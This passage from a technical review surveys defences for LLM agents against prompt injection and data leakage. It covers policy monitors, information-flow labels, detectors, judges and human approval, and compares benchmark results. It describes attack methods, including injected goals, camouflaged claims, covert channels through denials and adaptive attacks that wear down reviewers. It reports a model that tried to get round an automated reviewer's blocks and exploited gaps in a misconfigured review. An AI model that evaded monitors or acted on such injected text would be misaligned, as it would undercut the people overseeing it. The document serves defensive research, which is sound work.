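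In most of the semantic attacks, the harm is in the content the agent writes. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to produce a walking route across a campus, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent has to summarize interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". The policy can ensure that the agent writes to the right file, but the correct and harmful versions need the same call, so it permits both. Better data might make some of these cases checkable. For example, if the campus published its closed paths in a standard format, code could compare the route with them.

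The semantic group also includes requests that delegate to text the attacker controls, such as "follow the instructions in this notice". The analysis is deliberately pessimistic in treating the hole as permitting every tool. In a real run, the writer would write rules based on the notice, and those rules might still block the attack. Unlike with a false summary, the attacker may be able to make calls unrelated to the user's request.

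A single AgentDojo goal, which only requires the agent to include a particular sentence in its final answer, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks. It succeeded on all 20 user tasks in the travel setting with each of four models, which makes 80 of the 223 successes. Without this goal, Sapien would permit 143 of 3,716 attacks, or 3.8%, and semantic attacks would fall from 4.8% to 2.8% of the total. Such attacks still belong in the count for applications whose users act on the agent's advice.

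The loose policies are ordinary mistakes that could have been avoided using Sapien's language. On Toolathlon, a policy often named the right folder or code repository but not the exact file, so an attacker could change other files there. In one AgentDojo case, the policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient.

Sapien often leaves read-only tools unrestricted as a deliberate compromise, because the policy writer cannot predict which pages the agent will need. Shi and colleagues made a similar choice for Progent, which allows non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. Such policies permit an AgentDojo attack that asks the agent only to visit a web address of the attacker's choice. Requiring every address to come from the user's request would stop the attack, but would also prevent the agent from following links in search results.

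### What the choice of attacks leaves untested

The difference between 5% and 30% mostly reflects how researchers chose the attacks. Many of AgentDojo's goals are unrelated to the user's task, so they need a call that a good policy has no reason to allow. The Toolathlon goals start from the task's own tools and data, which leaves out these easily blocked attacks. An attacker who knew about a monitor would have good reason to choose goals like Toolathlon's. Neither figure estimates how often real attackers would succeed, because nobody sampled the goals from real attacks.

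Testing only one or two attack goals per task also leaves much of each policy unexamined. A policy that blocks those goals might permit another that nobody thought of. The count also treats all goals as equally serious, so a misleading sentence counts as much as a stolen payment.

The score also depends on the choice of user tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li and Wen (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for having few open-ended tasks and few cases where the agent should follow a third party's instructions. Sapien would have to fill more holes from outside text in such tasks. The worst-case assumptions count every hole an attacker could influence as a complete failure, so Sapien's score would probably be lower.

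### What happens if the writer makes a mistake

The analysis assumes that no attacker has compromised the policy writer, but it allows for the writer's mistakes because it examines the policies that the models wrote. The loose policies in the table are such mistakes. The analysis detects a mistake only if it helps achieve one of the chosen goals, so it misses rules that are too broad in other ways.

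As *AGENTCAP* acknowledges, enforcement cannot fix a policy that permits too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems typically use an unvalidated model call to translate ordinary language into a policy, so nothing guarantees that the policy is correct.

Studies of other kinds of policy show how such translations can fail. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a model to turn 372 access rules written in English into code with a single prompt. The code did not correctly express 62.5% of the prohibitions, and it omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the rules that depended on who owned a record. Code with errors like these can still compile. If it leaves out a phrase such as "for their team", the permission covers everyone. Breaking the job into steps and testing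 the output raised the share of fully correct policies from 15.3% to 50.3%.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to extract rules from the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. Of the candidate rules, 37% of the airline's and 13% of the retailer's had structural defects. One rule required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, which blocked the lookup tools it needed for authentication. Ordinary code caught these defects by comparing the rules with the tool schemas. That method cannot catch a well-formed rule that is weaker than the original text, and one such rule later let an attack add a calendar entry.

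These error rates don't transfer directly to Sapien, whose writer handles one request at a time and checks its own draft. On AgentDojo, loose policies let four attacks succeed in 3,796 tests, which suggests that recent models write fairly tight rules for short tasks. Loose policies let 12 attacks succeed in only 212 tests on Toolathlon, which suggests that tight rules are harder to write for longer tasks.

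Even a policy that follows the user's request perfectly is limited by what the request contains. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found 16 successful attacks in 288 tests. Twelve involved requests to pay a bill and four involved refunds, and none of the requests named the account.

NOMOS takes its rules from an organisation's standing policy, which can contain limits that no user would think to mention. In the banking tests, its rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that already appeared in the transaction history. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of the genuine bill, because the account number for that bill appeared only in the file.

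## Whether tracking data flows stops leaks through permitted calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to write an agenda for Monday's team meeting and email it to Bob in sales. While gathering material, the agent opens a salary spreadsheet that only the user and Priya in human resources may see, then proposes an email to Bob that includes the line "Dana earns $92,000". The policy permits `send_email`, Bob is the recipient the user specified, and the body is a payload argument that may contain any text. A rule that examines only this call will allow it, because nothing in the email shows that the salary came from a restricted file.

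A rule can catch the leak if it takes into account what the agent has read. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file would stop the salary, but it would also stop the agenda. Data-flow labels allow a more precise rule by recording who may see each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design that would handle Bob's email in three steps:

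1. The application labels each source with its permitted readers. The spreadsheet gets {user, Priya} and the old meeting notes get {user, Priya, Bob}.
2. Text derived from both sources may go only to people who may see both, so its label is the intersection, {user, Priya}.
3. Before an email leaves, the monitor checks that every recipient is in the label. Bob isn't, so the monitor denies the call. It would allow the same email to Priya.

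Other labels record integrity, meaning whether data came from a trusted source. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted, and a policy can require payments to depend only on trusted data. *SPA* (2026) traces the two kinds of label to older security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

The second step is the difficult one, because nobody can reliably determine which parts of its input a language model used to write a sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that the output depends on everything the model has read. This assumption makes the check hard to evade. Even if the agent paraphrases the salary, translates it, encodes it or spreads it over five emails, each email still has the restrictive label.

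The same assumption causes overblocking. Once the agent has opened the spreadsheet, the monitor also blocks an email to Bob that says only "See you at 10". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how labels accumulate until every piece of data is labelled "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It proposes labels based on an estimate of how much information a text carries about each source. The monitor would then allow more harmless emails, but the estimates could be wrong.

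### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Under the strictest definition of secrecy, noninterference, changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can observe. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, state a version for agents, whose behaviour is partly random. Hold everything the agent reads constant except the secret s, and let Out(s) be the probability distribution of everything that leaves the system, including the final answer. For any two secrets s₀ and s₁, noninterference requires that

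> d(Out(s₀), Out(s₁)) ≤ δ

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If δ is 0.01, changing the secret changes the probability of any observation by at most one percentage point. The condition has to hold in every situation an attacker could create. It covers paraphrases and codes because it compares the complete output instead of searching for the secret. However, no finite number of test runs can establish that it holds. Li and colleagues use it as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE meets it.

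Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive, since in practice it would ban almost any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. They prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. For any fixed sequence of calls, the data those calls write to public places must be the same whatever the secret is. The property does not cover the agent's reasons for choosing that sequence. If an agent visits a partner's website only when a secret merger is going ahead, the visit reveals the merger even though the web address contains nothing secret.

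### What a review before the run cannot settle

Checking every call takes time, so a developer might prefer to prove in advance that a tool is safe and remove its runtime check. Li and colleagues prove a limit on this approach. Their example is the email add-on described earlier. Its code and schema are the same whether its instructions tell the model to use a fixed template or to copy in a password.

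The theorem has two conditions:

1. The review reaches the same judgement about a safe version and a leaking version.
2. An attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version violates noninterference through the tool in question.

If both hold, a sound procedure that decides from this judgement alone must keep the runtime check for both versions, because the same judgement leads to the same decision. Removing the check for the safe version would also remove it for the leaking one.

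The theorem would not apply if the add-on's code filled in the template itself, because a review of the code could then distinguish the versions and the first condition would fail. A reviewer who also reads the instructions might notice an order to copy a password, but the condition would still hold if the attacker could reword the instructions to change their meaning without affecting the reviewer's judgement. The theorem does not guarantee that a runtime check will catch the leak, but the check has evidence the reviewer lacked, such as the actual body of the email and the files the agent has read.

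PACE makes two checks just before each call. A path check traces where values came from and looks for a route from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. An authority check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. PACE also searches the arguments for registered secrets and a fixed set of their encodings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this search misses paraphrases, translations and secrets split into fragments.

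Researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three families of models and compared it with other defences. Each comparison covered one group of attacks on one model. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, tied for the lowest in 14 and was beaten in three. On the full benchmarks, it reduced utility by at most three percentage points.

The tested configuration does not have PACE's full guarantee. In the certified configuration, a call that the path check blocks stays blocked. The tested configuration can restore that call if the authority check approves it, and can release some low-impact calls that fail part of the authority check. Even the certified configuration covers only routes that its records represent.

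A separate test of PACE's components shows why the researchers loosened the design. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, the path check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check, which covers what a call may affect, also stopped every attack on its own and kept utility at 64.6%. Most of PACE's measured security therefore comes from the authority check, so these results are weak evidence about whether PACE stops secrets from leaking in the body of a permitted email. The complete system can also reduce utility by more than three points. In the same test, it halved utility on a sample of AgentDyn tasks, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

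### Keeping restricted data out of the conversation

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces overblocking by hiding data from the model that plans the calls. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model writes a call with `#read_emails_0` as the message. FIDES then replaces the variable with the emails' text, and the monitor checks that text's label before the call runs. The planning model never reads the emails, so the conversation keeps its original label and later calls are unaffected.

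To summarize the emails, FIDES uses a separate model with no tools and stores its output in another variable. If the next step depends on the content, such as whether an email requests a meeting, FIDES can restrict the separate model to a yes-or-no answer and show that answer to the planner. One answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. But ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a policy that uses them to protect secrets also needs to limit how many are revealed.

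Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without these restricted answers. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and concluded that none actually violated the policy. The labels were close to ideal because the researchers had marked every data field used in any AgentDojo attack as untrusted. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack. "Labels only" means the same checks without hidden variables.

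| Setting | Unprotected | Labels only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

GPT-4o often confused the variables, and o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score to 68%. But a better model cannot recover all of the loss. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because its details come from untrusted text. An attacker can also still make the separate model write a false summary, because labels record where text came from, not whether it is true.

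*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to terminal commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command in an isolated environment and records which files the command opens and which network addresses it contacts. The command's label combines the labels of these files and addresses with the conversation's label. A proxy checks each network request before sending it, because data can't be taken back once sent. File changes stay in a temporary layer until the command finishes and the monitor has checked them.

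This design lets a network rule depend on the data involved. A fixed allowlist must permit or block a website entirely, even though fetching a page is usually harmless unless the web address contains a secret.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read an injected instruction. None of 40 attacks succeeded, compared with 51 of 51 in an unrestricted environment. When nobody was available to approve blocked actions, agents using Flowsh completed 30 of 51 office-style task runs, compared with 48 without restrictions. All 21 failures came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, where agents completed six of 27 runs. Such tasks are common, for example when an agent answers an outsider's email using internal documents.

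The tested policy also makes a deliberate exception when everything the agent has read is trusted. The agent may then send confidential data anywhere, on the assumption that no attacker influenced the decision. This exception could let the salary email to Bob through if the spreadsheet and notes were both trusted and the agent made a mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the exception, but more actions that are harmless would then need approval.

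### Leaks through denials and choices

Labels follow data, so they can miss information that the agent infers from a monitor's behaviour. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) studies leaks through denials. If a monitor returns one message for a protected file and another for a missing file, the agent can infer from a denial that the file exists. It can then put this fact in a permitted email. No tool has returned any restricted data, so ordinary labels do not mark the email as restricted. A series of denials can reveal more, such as which records an organisation protects.

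Chinaei relates this to the covert channels that Lampson described in 1973, which carry information through mechanisms not designed for communication. Here, the channel is the agent's memory of the denial.

Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each denial, treats the next call as influenced by it, and blocks that call. In a test with three attack scenarios, ARM stopped the one that used a denial, while a monitor that tracked only returned data let it through. The rule is deterministic, but it also blocks harmless calls that follow a denial, and it would stop many of the retries that let agents using Sapien recover from mistaken denials on Toolathlon. A less restrictive fix is to return the same message for missing and protected files, although the agent then gets less help in correcting its mistakes.

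An agent can also reveal a secret by which permitted call it makes, for example by picking a meeting time based on whether a merger is going ahead. A monitor can prevent this by giving every externally visible call the label of everything the agent has read. But that brings back the overblocking, and information can still leak through timing, such as how long the agent takes to reply. Costa and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, and Li and colleagues do not prove a limit on what an observer can learn from PACE's refusals.

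### When a model decides whether a text reveals a secret

Some assistants must still write to outsiders after reading private records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which is designed for this situation. FlowSeal takes labels from existing ownership information, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Code intercepts every outgoing message or edit. If the assistant has read protected records and the owner has not approved the recipient, the code sends the records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which answers SAFE or BLOCKED. The separate model does not see the conversation, and the assistant cannot skip the check.

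Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly outputs SAFE. They assume that the labels are correct and that every outgoing message passes through the code.

FlowSeal was tested against three kinds of manipulation that need no injected instructions. One presents the disclosure as joint work on a shared document, another gets the agent to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged, and the third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. When the only defence was a prompt telling the agent to check identity and consent, 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items leaked, depending on the attack. With FlowSeal, 0.5% to 2.3% leaked.

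In another test, Shim and colleagues replaced the separate model with a fixed answer, which shows how much the system depends on that model's judgement. The leak rates below are for the attack that uses a shared document.

| Answer from the separate model | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

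Always blocking left the agent unable to complete any task, because every recipient in the test was unknown and no owner responded to requests for consent. This version should have blocked every such message, so the 1.3% leak rate may reflect mistakes by the language model that scored the results.

The separate model's main weakness is that it can miss paraphrased information. It can also miss a fact split across several messages that each look harmless alone. It can be too strict as well. When owners were willing to consent, FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the items the recipient was entitled to, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences tested, partly because its agent asked for consent less often. The tests excluded prompt injection. A hijacked agent would write the text that the separate model reads, so an attacker could try to manipulate that model too.

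*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that uses models to detect flows that simple labels miss. NeuroTaint examines the record of a finished run, so it can report a leak but cannot prevent one. It tracks sources across sessions, including data that an agent saves to memory and uses days later. For each sensitive call, it first looks for wording copied from a source, then compares meanings using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. If neither method finds a link, a language model estimates whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.

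Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved text that had been paraphrased repeatedly. FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms, but it was built to block calls. It assumes that data may have reached a call whenever a path exists, which is sensible for a monitor but produces false alarms in this test. NeuroTaint is accurate enough to help an investigator, but it would be a weak basis for a guarantee, because an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that the tool misses.

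How much of the leakage problem deterministic code can handle depends on what the agent has to send after reading a secret. If the labels are correct and a monitor checks every exit, code can guarantee that no text from a conversation containing the salaries reaches Bob. To let the harmless agenda through as well, something has to decide that it reveals no salary, and for free text that decision currently needs a model or a person. Developers can avoid some of these decisions by having a separate agent without access to the spreadsheet write the agenda. That agent's email to Bob has no restrictive label, so the monitor can allow it without judging the text.

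## What model-level defences and human approval add

When code cannot determine what a text means, developers can ask a person to judge it or use a model-level defence, which relies on a model's judgement. A model-level defence offers no guarantee, because an attacker may find words that lead the model to the wrong answer.

### Training, marking, detectors and judges

Developers can train the agent's own model to ignore injected text. Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024, in which the model learns that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and that both outrank text from tools. The model trains on examples where these sources conflict and is rewarded for obeying the higher-ranked one. A related method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to a request with an injection in its data, and trains the model to prefer the answer that ignores the injection. OpenAI's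 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated form of this training, in which an agent called GPT-Red writes attacks and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks.

Marking, also called spotlighting, leaves the model unchanged. The application puts markers around outside text or between its words, and uses the prompt to instruct the model to treat marked text as data. In a review of earlier work, Aljumaily and colleagues write that the method's inventors reported a drop in attack success on GPT models from over 50% to under 2%. The inventors tested a fixed set of attacks, and the method works only if the model follows the instruction to treat marked text as data.

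A detector reads incoming text before the agent does and flags apparent injected instructions. This is hard when the text is supposed to contain instructions. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, hid requests to send out private files in README files, the guides that accompany software. Three pattern-based scanners flagged at least 90% of the files with hidden requests, but also 70% to 90% of clean ones, because installation guides are full of commands and addresses. A scanner made for prompt injection flagged 30% of both kinds, so its flags did not help distinguish them.

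Language models raised fewer false alarms in the same test. GPT-4o flagged none of the clean files and 90% of those with a request in the main text, but only 30% of those with the request behind a link. The other five models did worse on links. The test used older models with a one-line prompt, so a newer detector would probably catch more.

A judge assesses what the agent proposes to do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a judge called Auto-review, a second model that examines certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. If Auto-review classifies a command as unsafe, Codex blocks it and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. Sapien and FlowSeal also use judges.

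### Nine set-ups on the same 13 tasks

Aljumaily and colleagues compared model-level defences with monitors on the same tasks. Besides the simulations described earlier, they ran two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), as agents on 13 tasks with 12 tools. Each model went through 156 attack episodes and 78 harmless episodes under each defence. The detector was the same model as the agent, with a separate prompt to classify text.

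| Defence | Successful attacks, 1.5B | Successful attacks, 7B | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B | Harmless tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning and marking | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Marking and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Tool allowlist | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
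| Careful argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound capabilities | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Capabilities, marking and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

A tool allowlist alone did worse than marking and a detector on both models, so a deterministic check isn't always the stronger defence. Most of these attacks could use a tool that the task needed anyway. Task-bound capabilities, which also limit the values in each call to those the task justifies, stopped nearly all the attacks. With this monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes.

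Every attack that got past the capabilities came from one task, in which the agent had to write a status report about a pressure reading and the injected text told it to include a false statement. The 156 episodes were spread over 13 tasks, 12 for each. In this task, the small model wrote the false statement in two episodes and the larger model in all 12. The monitor let the report through because the user had asked for one. Because of the monitor, a false report was the only attack that could succeed, and how often it did depended on the model.

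Marking and a detector removed these last attacks. They did not measurably reduce task completion on the 7B model, but on the 1.5B model they reduced it from 71% to 44%, probably because a model that small is a poor detector and flags harmless text. With only 78 harmless episodes, both percentages are uncertain by about ten points, but the drop is too large to be chance.

The capabilities also helped when there was no attacker. Without a monitor, the small model took an unauthorised action in 40% of harmless episodes. The tool allowlist reduced this to 4%, and the capabilities reduced it to zero. Completion rose from 50% to 71% because these actions no longer made tasks fail.

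The simple and careful argument checks performed about equally in the live test because the models copied the attacker's values exactly. A more determined attacker would vary those values, perhaps by adding a second recipient, disguising a file path or chaining shell commands. In the earlier count of 33 such variants, the simple checks let through three times as many as the careful checks. A test that uses only fixed attacks can therefore make a badly written monitor look as good as a careful one.

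The researchers gave the capabilities exactly the permissions that their scoring program counted as authorised. The 1% and 8% results therefore depend on a perfect policy, which a model or a person would still have to write. The researchers also used fixed attacks and two models that are far weaker than the leading ones.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker can usually repeat an attack that fails. Aljumaily and colleagues used their measured rates to calculate how often the best of their fixed attacks would succeed within ten independent attempts. The success rate would be 91% on the small model and 85% on the larger one against the warning in the prompt, 84% and 60% against the warning and marking, and 38% and 0% against marking and a detector. It would be only 8% on either model against the capabilities, because repeating a forbidden call doesn't make it permissible.

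Their simulation assumed that model-level defences weaken with every attempt, and attack success against all of them rose to 100%. The results with the real 7B model were better. Its detector never failed, which is evidence against that assumption, at least for fixed attacks.

A real attacker would also try different wordings. In a separate measurement, the 1.5B model made an injected call in 12 of 24 trials when the call was presented as a requirement of the document's owner, but in only 1 of 24 when it was presented as an urgent system notice. An evaluator who tested only the system notice would have thought the model safe.

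An adaptive attacker looks for such differences systematically. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 recent defences this way. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, most of the defences had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Zhan and colleagues (2025) got past eight defences for agents more than 50% of the time. Jia and colleagues (2025) broke SecAlign and a similar training method, StruQ, and found that both also made the model less useful. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks got past a filter that had stopped every fixed attack.

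These defences all fail because an attacker needs only one text that gets past the detector and still makes the agent follow it. Each failed attempt helps the attacker choose the next wording.

### How well the newest models resist

The leading models of 2026 resist injection much better than small open models do. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which cut failures from about one in 27 attacks to one in 480. OpenAI used GPT-Red both for this test and for training, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

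Gray Swan, the security company that ran the public competition described earlier, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Astra and Opus 5 results may come from different versions of the test, so they don't establish which model is more robust.

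Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, a standard statistical rule shows that this result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports similar or better results on every injection test it includes.

Results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios must therefore have resisted every attempt while others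 failed within a few, a difference that an average rate doesn't show. VentureBeat also reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and that safeguards reduced this to 2.09%.

A monitor helps most when the model is weak or under heavy attack, while the model's own robustness matters most for attacks that need no forbidden call, such as putting a false statement in a permitted report. Raising the model's resistance to such attacks from 96.23% to 99.79% would make them succeed about 18 times less often, but a better allowlist would have no effect on them.

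### Asking a person

Developers can have the monitor pause certain calls until a person approves them, or they can use the prompt to tell the agent when to ask for approval. A hijacked agent can ignore the prompt and not ask, but it cannot skip the monitor's pause.

OpenAI uses the second arrangement by default, with a confirmation policy that tells the agent to get approval before making purchases or sending certain messages. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data hardly changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Asking for approval helps most when the agent can detect that an action is consequential before taking it, and it may not detect that it is about to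 leak data by mistake.

Human reviewers tire and can miss things. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls and a hijacked agent keeps asking. The chance that at least one harmful call gets through after k requests is

> 1 − 0.9ᵏ

which is 65% after ten requests and 90% after 22. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated reviewers who also get worse with practice of this kind. Their reviewer starts by catching 90% of harmful calls, and each earlier request lowers that share by 7%, so after ten requests it is about 44%. Frequent requests about harmless calls lower it further. No real reviewer took part, so the results below show only what follows from these assumptions.

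With a reviewer and no monitor, a fully compromised agent eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired let one through in 92.6% of episodes. A rule in code that automatically denied every request after the first in an episode reduced severe actions to 17.3% of episodes, and a limit of two requests reduced them to 37.4%. The limit disrupts little legitimate work, because few legitimate tasks need many approvals.

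Adding a reviewer to the task-bound capabilities helped when the reviewer was asked about ordinary calls, such as writing a report, after the agent had read untrusted text. This reduced the compromised agent's success from 23.1% to 8.7% of episodes, but it required more than one approval request for every two harmless tasks, which is the sort of workload that tires reviewers. Asking about only the most dangerous calls had no benefit, because the monitor had already blocked all the harmful ones.

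The simulation assumes that a reviewer can recognise a harmful call. Kao and colleagues tested whether people notice injected text, although not in an approval prompt. They asked 15 people with technical backgrounds to suggest improvements to three README files each. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader didn't comment on the injected sentence, and in most of the others, the reader complained about its grammar or style. Nobody identified it as an attack. The result is a fair guide to what someone skimming a document will miss, but the instructions mentioned clarity and not security, so people who expected an attack would probably do better.

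An approval prompt can be easier to judge than a document because it can show the actual recipient, amount or file. The prompt should take these values from the tool call, because an attacker could influence the agent's summary. But a reviewer who sees only a report that, for example, a pressure is normal cannot tell whether the report is true. They also need the pressure reading and enough time to compare it with the report.

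### Can one model guard another?

An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that a developer who asks a second model whether an action looks dangerous has reintroduced "the exact same vulnerability one layer down". If the second model reads the attacker's text, the attacker can try to persuade it too. The article therefore says the check before an action should be ordinary code. It makes an exception for decisions that no schema can express, such as whether an email is phishing. It leaves those to a model and limits the damage from mistakes by keeping actions reversible and having people review the important ones.

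Supporters of judges can reply that a judge needn't have the power to permit anything. Let C be the set of calls that the code permits and J the set that the judge approves. If the judge can only deny calls, then

> calls that run = C ∩ J ⊆ C

An attacker who completely fools the judge can make only the calls in C, the same calls they could make without a judge. Sapien's judge has this limited role. If a judge can also grant exceptions, for instance by approving a payee that no rule allows, the calls that run become C ∪ J, and persuading the judge is enough to make a payment. The O'Reilly objection applies fully to a judge with that power.

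The reply is logically sound if C stays the same, but developers who trust a judge may write looser rules. FlowSeal's code is designed to let an assistant write to outsiders after reading private records, because a judge will examine each message. FlowSeal leaked far more private data when its judge always returned SAFE, so the judge made the system much safer, but a developer without a judge might not have permitted those messages at all.

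There is also some evidence that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's weakness exactly. In the live tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the 7B model obeyed injected text in 42% of episodes with a warning and marking. The rate fell to zero with the detector, which was the same model with a different prompt. A model can apparently recognise an instruction as suspicious even when it would have obeyed it mid-task. The attacks were fixed rather than adapted to the detector, though, so this doesn't contradict the results of Nasr and colleagues. An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool the model twice, which is harder than fooling it once but often possible.

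An attacker who can't get a call approved may still be able to make the judge refuse legitimate ones. Agents can also try to get round a refusal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where Auto-review had just blocked a command. In 5% of runs the model tried to get round the decision, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured review. GPT-6 Astra did neither. Code still has to enforce the judge's decision, since the agent may not comply with it.

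*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason to have a judge check the actual tool call, with its arguments, rather than a model's description of what it would do. It gave five models the same 600 attacks in two forms. In one, the model wrote an answer and GPT-5.4 judged whether it had gone along with the attack. In the other, the model had working tools in a sandbox, and code recorded any harm. Of 347 harmful outcomes in the sandbox, 291 (84%) came from cases in which the written answer had passed. That is close to the pass rate for all written answers (about 85%), so the judge's verdict barely predicted which cases would end in harm. The two forms were separate runs, and a model can behave differently each time, so the 291 cases weren't necessarily mistakes by the judge.

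### False reports

The judge's supporters are right that the code had no grounds to reject the report in the pressure task. A detector stopped the attack by finding the injected instruction. A judge could instead compare the report with the pressure reading, which would also catch a false report that the agent wrote by mistake or because of a forged maintenance note containing no instruction. The judge would need to get the reading from a source the attacker can't change. If it had only the documents the agent had read, it could accept the false report because of the same forged note.

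Code can do part of this job. The application could copy the sensor reading into a fixed field and calculate whether it is within the safe range, so that the agent writes only the explanation. The most dangerous false statement would then be impossible, whatever the model did. A judge or a person would still have to check whether the explanation fits the number. Code can help here because the central fact is a number that a trusted system records. A summary of an interview has no such field, so the judge would have to check the whole summary.

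### Biased recommendations

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested injected text that contains no obvious command. A document describes an investment fund's risk as medium-high, and the attacker adds a passage in the style of an analyst's comment, arguing that this is too cautious and the true risk is low. Without a defence, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported the risk as low. It didn't need to call any tool, so a monitor that checks tool calls would have had nothing to check.

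Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an obvious instruction to ignore its task, but the disguised attack succeeded in 14.4% of trials. Training a model to distrust commands evidently doesn't teach it to distrust claims as well. The next table gives the success rate of disguised attacks under several defences. The detector is Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. In the paraphrasing defence, another model rewrites the document in neutral language before the agent reads it.

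| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Marking | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The detector barely helped, and it cut Haiku's task completion from 94.4% to 77.8%, mostly by blocking documents unnecessarily. Marking helped only one of the three models. Paraphrasing worked best, probably because it removes the authoritative tone and leaves the facts. It was weakest on financial documents, where up to 13.3% of attacks still succeeded. An attacker could also try to write a claim that survives paraphrasing. The documents were synthetic and a language model scored the answers, so the exact rates may not apply to real reports.

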